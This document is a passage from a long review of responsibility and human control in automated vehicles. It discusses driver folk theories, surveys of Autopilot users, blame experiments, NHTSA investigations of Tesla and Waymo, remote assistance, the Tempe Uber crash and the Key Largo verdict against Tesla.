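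The paper reports no drivers who rejected responsibility. But the researchers kept only themes that at least five drivers mentioned, so up to four could have rejected it without appearing in the results. The drivers who accepted responsibility did not all mean the same thing by it. One said that a wreck would be the driver's own fault and not Tesla's. Another expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot, which is a prediction about liability, not an admission of guilt.

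One of the propositions listed in Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. The interviews support a different claim, that people watch more closely when worried. Many drivers accepted responsibility in principle but still let their attention drop.

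### How drivers explain their cars to themselves

Drivers cannot look up why their car braked, so they make up informal explanations of how it works, based on experience rather than technical knowledge. Perry and Ammari call these *folk theories*. They interviewed 16 drivers, who had all owned their cars for at least six months and 12 of whom drove Teslas.

Many of the theories concern what a car can perceive, and drivers often put them in human terms. One man thought his car stopped in busy streets because it sensed too many things at once. Another, who had driven across Montana and North Dakota, thought the system needed steady input and could not keep going on an empty road. A third said his car tried to stop at the crest of a hill because it could not see the road beyond. Other theories concern how the car makes decisions. One driver said that at complicated junctions the car would be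 trying to "figure out which way to go" and would sometimes choose the wrong road.

Drivers use these ideas to decide when to intervene, or whether to switch the automation on at all. The man whose car chose wrong roads at junctions usually takes over at similar ones. Another avoids Autopilot near crowds of tourists. A driver whose car followed a painted line towards a concrete barrier at a construction site now takes the wheel whenever he sees lines run under a barrier.

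A rule like the last one can be useful even if the theory behind it is wrong. In Vaassen's terms, the driver knows what makes a difference to the outcome. But he learned the rule from a failure he noticed in time, and it does not prepare him for a different failure. Folk theories can also give false reassurance. A driver who has seen her car swerve around a deer may assume it would also detect a truck.

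Drivers mostly could not explain phantom braking. One woman suspected that the shadows of overpasses caused it. A man wondered whether an optical illusion had affected the front camera, but admitted he did not know what triggered the braking. He also said he was always a hundredth of a second away from grabbing the wheel, which he found exhausting.

Some interventions were accidental. Two drivers said a light tap on the brake was enough to switch the automation off. One of them also had to keep constant tension on the steering wheel to show he was there, and if he flinched and gripped it, he steered without meaning to.

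The drivers had few ways of checking their theories. Only one described using the button that sends a recording to the manufacturer's engineers, and he never found out what they did with it. Only one was able to share her Tesla's data logs, which she was entitled to under California's privacy rules. Perry and Ammari want manufacturers to explain the car's individual decisions and to let drivers see whether others have had the same trouble at the same place. Shared reports would be particularly useful because they could warn drivers of failures they have not yet experienced.

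Perry and Ammari did not compare the theories with logs or observe anyone driving, so their study shows how people say they decide to intervene. Thirteen of the 16 participants were men. The six-month rule also excludes anyone who tried the system, got scared and gave up. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which draws on interviews with 17 FSD users, has the same restriction.

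Folk theories can be accurate. Salehi et al. (2025) interviewed people about their early ideas of how Autopilot works and found most of them consistent with the system. The main weakness was that participants did not fully understand Autopilot's limits in city driving.

### How many owners treat their cars as self-driving

In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three systems by phone and online. They found that 53 per cent of General Motors Super Cruise users, 42 per cent of Tesla Autopilot users and 12 per cent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their systems as self-driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, announced the figures in October 2022 in *Despite warnings, many people treat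 partially automated vehicles as self-driving*.

With samples of this size, chance could shift the figures by up to about seven percentage points, too little to explain the low figure for Nissan. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may encourage them to think of it as self-driving. Mueller and colleagues believe design plays a part but caution that the three systems also have different kinds of owners.

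The question is open to interpretation, since one person might have been thinking of eating and another of sleeping. But all three groups said they were more likely to do things like eating or texting when the system was on, and an observational study supports them. *Finding windows of opportunity* (2025) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation through a month with a Tesla Model 3. The participants learned the sequence of Autopilot's attention reminders and discovered when they could do something else. The sample is too small to show how widespread this is, but the study does not rely on the participants' own accounts of their behaviour.

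JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that 58 per cent of 2,898 US vehicle owners correctly identified full automation, up from 43 per cent in 2024. Owners who know what full automation is should find it easier to see that their own cars lack it, but the survey does not show whether they make that connection. Fewer than one in four said they would be comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle. Four years earlier, a much larger share of Super Cruise and Autopilot users were happy to treat their less capable systems as fully self-driving. Regular use may have made those users more confident, or confident people may have been more likely to buy the cars.

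AAA Foundation's *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) covers 3,466 drivers from an online crowdsourcing platform, who do not represent drivers in general. Those who had bought their cars new rated their understanding of adaptive cruise control and lane centring higher than those who had bought used. When the researchers tested both groups, they found no such difference. Both groups had a moderate but incomplete understanding.

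### One driver who blamed himself

Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers football team, crashed his Tesla in Palo Alto in July 2026. As DeMattia reports in *'It's Always Your Fault'*, Shanahan said that Autopilot was on and he was doing 20 mph when his phone slid between the seats. He looked down for it, and the car veered into oncoming traffic and hit a Mercedes. The other driver was unhurt, but Shanahan broke his nose, his hand and three ribs.

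At a press conference in August, he said he had used Autopilot for nine years and was comfortable with it. He did not know whether it had malfunctioned or he had accidentally switched it off while reaching for the phone, but he said that either way "it is always your fault".

The second possibility is plausible, given how easily Perry and Ammari's drivers switched their systems off by accident. Shanahan can reasonably blame himself without knowing which happened, since he took his eyes off the road in both cases. Tesla might also be to blame if Autopilot malfunctioned, but his remark does not address that, and it is only one user's opinion about his own crash.

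### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Outsiders may judge such a crash differently from the person who caused it. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) ran three online experiments, with 786, 779 and 973 people, for *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an early version of a 2020 paper. The participants were US residents from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

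Participants read short stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. In most versions the car has a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first and is supposed to correct mistakes. Either of them can be a human or a machine. The experiments used two kinds of story:

- In a *missed intervention*, the main driver keeps the car heading towards a pedestrian and the second driver fails to swerve, so both make a mistake.
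- In a *bad intervention*, the main driver rightly stays in the lane and the second driver swerves into a pedestrian, so only the second driver makes a mistake.

For each driver, participants rated on a 100-point scale how blameworthy it was and how far it had caused the death. The researchers combined the two ratings. These are the averages for missed interventions in the first experiment:

| Main driver | Second driver | Blame for main driver | Blame for second driver |
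|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The second row describes a car like a Tesla on Autopilot. Its human supervisor gets 16 points more blame than the machine, but about as much as a human who supervises another human. The gap arises because the machine gets 11 points less than it does when another machine supervises it, though its 57 points is still a lot of blame. These participants were more lenient towards the machine but no harsher on the driver, so they did only half of what the idea of a moral crumple zone would predict.

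The second experiment produced a similar gap of 11 points between the supervisor and the machine or its manufacturer. Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so low expectations of machines do not explain the gap. The gap disappeared in the third experiment, where the choice was between killing one pedestrian and killing five. Awad and colleagues point out that what counts as a mistake is less obvious in such a dilemma. They leave open why people blame the machine less when both drivers clearly make a mistake.

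Awad and colleagues worry that juries will put too little blame on carmakers and that national safety rules may therefore be necessary. They note that before the 1960s US carmakers had little liability for injuries to people in their cars, because everyone blamed drivers for crashes, and that only regulation made carmakers build safer cars. The concern is reasonable, but jurors hear evidence and argue with one another before they decide, while the study's participants rated a short story on their own. Awad and colleagues also claim support from the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016, after which a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. They cite the same crash as a reason for asking the question, so it is weak independent evidence for their answer.

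### When people blame the machine more

In the same experiments, machines got most of the blame when only they had made a mistake. When a human was driving correctly and the machine swerved into a pedestrian, the machine got 84 points of blame and the human got 19. When a fully automated car failed to swerve, the car or its manufacturer got 76 points and the person inside got 33.

Awad and colleagues had reason to expect even harsher judgements of machines. They cite work by Bertram Malle and co-workers (2015) suggesting that people may blame robots more than humans for the same decision. They also cite an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and co-workers (2015) in which people lost trust in an algorithm faster than in a human who had made the same error. Several features of the experiments might explain the different results.

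The most important factor is probably whether the story includes a human who should have stepped in. In a story about a lone robot, there may be nobody else to blame. When Awad and colleagues added a human supervisor to the automated car, blame for the car or its manufacturer fell from 76 points to about 60, although the car had done the same thing.

The second experiment rules out another explanation, that people blame machines less for failing to act than for acting. This could have explained the result because the car stays in its lane when both drivers make a mistake and swerves when only one does. But the fully automated car in the second experiment also failed to act, and it got as much blame as a human driving alone.

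The dilemma in Malle's experiment, about sacrificing one person for many, does not seem to explain the difference either, because Awad's third experiment used a similar dilemma and did not find harsher judgements of machines. Perhaps it matters that Malle's participants judged a robot, while Awad's judged a car, a company or a programmer. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to settle this.

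Cases also differ in how much chance the human had to respond. Suryana and colleagues cite three papers, including Awad's, for the claim that people blame drivers disproportionately even when the system's limits leave them little opportunity to respond. Awad's experiments varied who was driving and whom participants could blame, but not how much time or warning the driver had, so that part of the claim rests on the other two papers. This matters for silent failures, because participants who read that a driver supervising the system "did not intervene" may assume she could easily have done so. They might judge her less harshly if they learned that she had two seconds to respond.

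### From blame to blameworthiness

A driver does not deserve blame just because most people blame her. The passenger in the fully automated car got 33 points although she had no part in the driving. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may think she accepted some responsibility by getting in. That view is possible, but it would apply equally to taxi passengers, and few people blame them for their drivers' mistakes.

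The ratings may also be an imprecise measure of blame. Participants gave much the same answers about blame as about causing the death, so the researchers could combine them, but the arguments about responsibility depend on distinguishing the two. Some of the passenger's 33 points may reflect only that she was in the car that killed somebody.

A poll cannot show what a driver knew or could control, but the judgements it records matter because public anger influences which products companies change and which rules governments adopt. Awad and colleagues expect people to respond to these incentives, for example by choosing cars whose design shifts blame to the machine. Companies could respond too. If a human supervisor reduces the blame for the car and its manufacturer by 16 points, a company that cares about its reputation has a reason to keep one in the driver's seat, whether or not anyone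 can supervise the car.

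## Records of automated vehicles in use

Crash records cover unstaged failures on ordinary roads. Many American crash records go to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and, unlike the NTSB, can press a manufacturer to recall its cars. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automation. When a supervised car hits an obstacle, the software and the driver have usually both failed to deal with it. A driverless car has no driver to step in when the software fails, so its record has to be read separately.

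### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas hit first responders' vehicles, as in Culver City. It closed the case in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on at the time or shortly before. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), analysts studied 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022 in detail, using video, data logs and the cars' event recorders. For the 510 later crashes, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

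| What the analysts concluded | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver switched off the automatic steering, apparently by accident | 111 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
| There was too little information to tell | 131 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated | 81 |
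| The car was using FSD Beta | 75 |
| Other | 37 |

The agency based its findings on the first three groups, 467 crashes in all. Of the 211 frontal crashes, 13 were fatal and killed 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, the analysts could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for ten seconds or more. The analysts also had data on what drivers did before 135 crashes. In 82 per cent of these, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78 per cent the driver did not steer or steered less than a second before impact.

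Fortune (2022) reported the agency's earlier finding that many of these drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla's monitoring system required, and still did nothing to avoid the crash.

The investigation shows what happens when supervision fails, but the figure of 82 per cent does not measure how often it fails. Drivers who braked in time mostly did not crash, so they are missing from the data, and nobody knows how many there were.

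At 70 mph, a driver with the average takeover time from laboratory studies, 2.72 seconds, would need almost exactly the distance the car travels in five seconds to react and stop. NHTSA's claim that attentive drivers could have avoided these crashes is therefore convincing when the hazard was visible for ten seconds, but weaker for the 50 crashes in which it was visible for less than five. The agency itself says only that prompt action could have made the fastest-developing crashes less severe.

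The accidental override crashes have a different cause. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off the automatic steering, but the cruise control stayed on and the car kept its speed. If the driver did not notice, nobody was steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. These drivers needed to know which tasks were theirs at that moment, and knowing more about how the software recognises trucks would not have helped them.

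NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched its steering off if the driver persisted, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The competing systems NHTSA tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver with a system that encouraged drivers to trust it. This makes it harder to treat the crashes as individual lapses, because NHTSA considered the misuse foreseeable and Tesla could have designed for it.

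### The recall and how drivers adapt

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse. It sent out a software update to make the warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which functions were on. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the cars, or almost 99 per cent, had the update by the end of 2025. This figure counts installations and does not show whether drivers paid more attention afterwards.

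On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a review of whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons. Twenty cars had crashed in the same ways as before after receiving the update. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released further updates that seemed to address the same problems, and the agency wanted to know why these were not part of the recall. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), testers who obscured the camera found that the update did not change when the warnings began.

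Nobody can tell from 20 crashes whether the update reduced the risk unless they know how far the updated cars had travelled. The camera test is more informative because it shows a specific way a driver could escape the stricter monitoring.

Studies that follow drivers for several weeks suggest that habits make this worse. In a four-week trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drivers using a Volvo's lane-centring system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end as at the beginning. The trial was small, but the new Tesla users mentioned earlier also learned to work around their attention reminders within a month. Carmakers should therefore test monitoring systems on people who have had a month to learn the systems' weaknesses.

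CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* describes a September 2026 letter from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. He asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards on drivers who block the camera or wear sunglasses or hats to interfere with it. The videos show that drivers could still sleep at the wheel, but not how common this is.

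### Two inquiries into Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has also been examining FSD, which Tesla now sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). One inquiry concerns poor visibility. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when their view is poor and warn the driver. Such a warning could alert drivers to a failure they might not otherwise notice.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found other crashes in similar conditions in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on improved warning software in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash. Tesla's analysis suggests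 that the new version might have affected three of the nine incidents.

In March 2026, the agency upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that can lead to a recall. It planned to study six more incidents and find out which cars had the improved software (NHTSA, 2026).

NHTSA opened the other inquiry, which concerns traffic law, in October 2025 with *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). It covers about 2.9 million cars, and the allegations include driving through red lights. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that complaints had risen from 58 to 62 by December, and that many drivers said the car gave no warning before behaving erratically. These complaints are not findings, but if they are accurate, the supervisor must watch for sudden wrong actions by the car as well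 as for obstacles it has missed.

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three deadly US crashes in which one of the systems was reportedly on. This does not show that the system caused the crash, and outsiders had little chance of finding out whether it did because the federal records were redacted.

### Crashes without a denominator

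Calculating a crash rate requires counts of crashes and miles driven, and both are uncertain for supervised cars. Tesla does not learn of every Autopilot crash. A car can report a crash only if it has a mobile signal and an intact antenna, and Tesla mostly receives data when an airbag or a similar device has deployed. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record.

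Counting different kinds of crashes can badly distort safety comparisons. If two groups of cars are equally safe, but an analyst counts only crashes in which an airbag deployed for one group and all police-reported crashes for the other, the first group will look about five and a half times safer. Road type also matters, because drivers tend to use Level 2 systems on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

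Unlike Tesla, most makers of Level 2 systems rely on customers to report crashes, so a company that collects data automatically may appear worse because it learns of more crashes. NHTSA therefore based its finding against Tesla on the circumstances of the crashes rather than a simple count of reports. The Standing General Order requires reports of many minor collisions from driverless vehicles but mainly serious ones from Level 2 cars, and it does not require companies to report mileage.

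Manufacturers also control much of the evidence. In the visibility inquiry, Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all 55 documents in the public file were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

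Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard for European regulators, claims that FSD is at least as safe as the alternatives on various measures. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, told NHTSA in June that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete statistics. Tesla's claim might still be true, but outsiders would need data on crashes, miles driven and types of road to check it. Until they have it, nobody can tell from these records whether supervised cars are safer or more dangerous than ordinary ones.

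### How often Waymo's cars crash

The evidence is better for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because it publishes how many miles its cars have driven without anyone behind the wheel. The latest peer-reviewed comparison of its crash rates covers 56.7 million of these miles. Waymo's own safety researchers wrote it (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*).

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises this study and an earlier one by the same group. The earlier study compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks, which are estimates of how often people crash in comparable conditions. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 per cent fewer crashes that the police recorded. The researchers corrected for vehicle and road type, and for human drivers' unreported crashes. The last correction favours Waymo, but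 it is reasonable because people often fail to report small collisions.

The larger study divided crashes into 11 types, which is helpful because an overall average could hide a type in which the software does worse than people. Collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most, and injury crashes involving only one vehicle also fell significantly.

Insurance claims provide a partial check, since claimants have no reason to make Waymo look good. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, it had 86 and 90 per cent fewer. Waymo researchers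 co-wrote the first version of the comparison, so it is not fully independent either, but the results agree and the differences are too large to be due to chance.

A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on US roads, so a study of 56.7 million miles provides a lot of evidence about injuries but very little about deaths. Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, about three times as many as the study covers, and its software and territory keep changing. The results apply only to Waymo, in the places where it has chosen to operate.

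Crash rates do not include some failures, such as a car passing a school bus while children are getting off but hitting nobody. On 10 November 2026, CBT News reported that NHTSA was reviewing a software fix for this behaviour in 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo completed the fix in November 2025. In the language of meaningful human control, a car with an excellent injury record can still fail to track the reason for stopping behind a school bus.

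### The people who help driverless cars

When a driverless car encounters a situation it cannot handle, it can send a request for help to a human over a data connection. This is called *remote assistance*. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies about it, and his office summarised their answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Markey is a critic of the industry, but most of the factual details come from the companies.

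Remote workers generally do not steer, brake or accelerate. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of an unusual road closure. A driverless truck sends a request for help, a worker interprets the situation and suggests a response, and the truck follows the suggestion only if its software finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the motorway. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, workers can suggest a course or approve one the vehicle proposes that is outside its usual limits.

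Some companies let remote workers move a car as well as give it advice. Tesla's remote workers can drive a car at up to 10 mph. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some of Waymo's American staff can make a stopped car move forward at 2 mph to get it out of a traffic lane, though the company said they had done this only in training.

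Workers depend on images and sound from the vehicle, which arrive late. Waymo reported an average delay of 150 milliseconds each way for its American workers and 250 for those in the Philippines. At 30 mph, a car travels over three metres in 250 milliseconds. The delay hardly matters when a car is waiting at a closed road, and a person probably needs much longer than that to understand the scene. It would matter in an emergency, though remote advice is poorly suited to emergencies anyway.

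Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 70 remote helpers on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. They cannot watch every car continuously, so they mostly have to wait for requests. This spares them the constant watching required of a supervising driver, but they can help only when the software detects that it has a problem. If the software misses a truck and does not register the failure, it sends no request.

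The companies all said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the NTSB found that one Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The worker did not operate the brake, but their answer helped determine whether the car stopped. The advice was therefore a form of control, exercised by someone whom neither the passenger nor the children could see.

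Remote assistance therefore moves part of the human control to an office. The rest lies with the people who decide when a car requests help, what the workers see and which suggestions the software may reject. Meeting the tracing condition depends on what those people know and what records they keep. Aurora records every session under the worker's own user ID, which would help an investigator identify who gave a particular piece of advice. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their workers intervene. May Mobility argued that such figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead. That is a fair reason to define the figures carefully, but it does little to justify publishing none.

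### Safer with less control

People with more control over an automated vehicle are not necessarily safer. Waymo passengers control almost nothing about the driving, yet their cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. Autopilot drivers can brake or steer at any moment, but many of those in the Autopilot investigation crashed even though they had working brakes and several seconds to react to a visible hazard.

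These records show that more user control does not always mean more safety. A company that keeps a human in charge of a supervised car cannot simply claim to have chosen the cautious option, since the human may be unable to supervise it well. The records do not prove that driverless cars are safer than supervised ones, because no study cited here compares the two on the same roads and the supervised cars lack a reliable crash rate.

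The passenger still gives up control. If the car starts to pass a school bus, she may see the children and be unable to stop the car. She depends on Waymo to repair the fault and on a regulator to check the repair. This may be well worth it for someone who cannot drive, but safe transport is different from control, and a low crash rate should not be counted as evidence of both.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that they have no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal, accelerator or mirrors. Passengers therefore have no pedal to brake with if they notice a danger. The agency opened an audit the same day, partly to examine whether Tesla had certified the cars by treating some federal safety standards as inapplicable to them. In October it began assessing a petition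 that alleges, from video footage, that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate the allegation.

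## Accidents and court cases examined one by one

Investigators and courts have to work out from the details of a case who should answer for a particular death, because crash rates do not show this. The same details help to show whether the system tracked the relevant reasons and whether anybody met the tracing condition.

### Blaming the nearest human

People often blame the operator when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

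One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator for an important water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the blocked pipe that started the accident had caused trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

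Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly under its certification if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the interaction between pilot and autopilot fails, only the pilot is left to blame.

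Not every accident follows this pattern. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led technicians to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not detect the error unless a patient felt pain. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, the manufacturer was already known to be at fault. Elish expects moral crumple zones to appear mainly in the first days after a highly publicised accident.

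The idea combines two claims, that the operator had little control and that the operator took blame that belonged at least partly to other people. One can be true without the other. A driver can also take most of the blame and deserve it. Headlines show whom people blamed, but only a detailed investigation can show what the operator could have done.

### What the Tempe car detected

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo with experimental software that did all the driving, and it paid an operator to sit behind the wheel and supervise. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

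| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
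| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because there was no crosswalk and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing elsewhere. Yet Uber trained its operators to look out for such people, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely.

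Uber had also restricted the car's reaction to emergencies. If avoiding a collision required very hard or abrupt braking, the software waited one second before acting, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Uber relied on the operator to step in during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car sounded an alarm and slowed down gently instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe.

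Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems within nine months of the crash, so they could probably have solved them before it. Volvo, which had an interest in the result, later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

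The car failed the tracking condition in two ways. At first it failed at world-tracking, since it detected something but did not represent a person crossing the road. In the last 1.2 seconds it had registered the danger, but it failed at reason-tracking. Uber had given more weight to avoiding false alarms than to reducing the harm to whoever was in front of the car, a rule that better sensors would not have changed.

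### What the Tempe operator and her employer could have done

The operator had a working brake and a clear line of sight. The pedestrian was about 107 metres ahead when the radar first detected her. At 44 mph, the car needed about 22 metres to stop, assuming the braking that the police thought possible on that road. An attentive operator could have waited about four seconds before braking and still stopped in time. That is well above the average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found.

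Video from inside the car shows the operator looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction, and her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Television stations repeatedly played footage from the car in which the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that people could see much further than the footage suggests. Viewers who relied on it would therefore have underestimated how much time the operator had to react.

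Her employer, Uber, had good reason to expect something like this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine of them. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked hers. She received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. To run more cars, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each one that autumn. It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing.

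The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

The legal consequences fell much more heavily on the operator than on Uber. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The company had already settled with members of the victim's family. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

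The minimal version of the tracing condition was probably met. The operator had trained for three weeks and driven the route 73 times, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also require that whoever approved the one-second delay and the removal of the second operator recognised their own responsibility at the time. A company with no one in charge of assessing those risks is unlikely to meet that standard.

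The Tempe crash therefore fits only half of Elish's idea. The operator was the only person to face a criminal charge, although other people had designed the software and the job, but she did not lack control. Elish, who wrote before the final investigation report, questions whether companies should create such a job at all, and experiments on vigilance support her doubts. But those experiments mostly concern people who are trying to watch the road, so they cannot excuse an operator who was watching a show. They do make Uber's conduct harder to excuse, since the NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of supervising automation.

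### The Key Largo verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

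McGee testified that he trusted the technology too much and expected the car to warn him and brake for an obstacle. Tesla said after the trial that his foot had been on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. He could have left the phone on the floor or stopped the car to pick it up.

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 70-page opinion in which a court let a case against Tesla go to trial because a reasonable jury could find that Autopilot's design was defective. The victims were outside the car and had not agreed to any risk. Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking.

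In August 2025 the jury put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla owed $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and that it had turned down a $60 million settlement. The $43 million is Tesla's third of almost $130 million in total compensation. The punitive damages are a separate punishment, so the $243 million does not measure Tesla's share of the fault.

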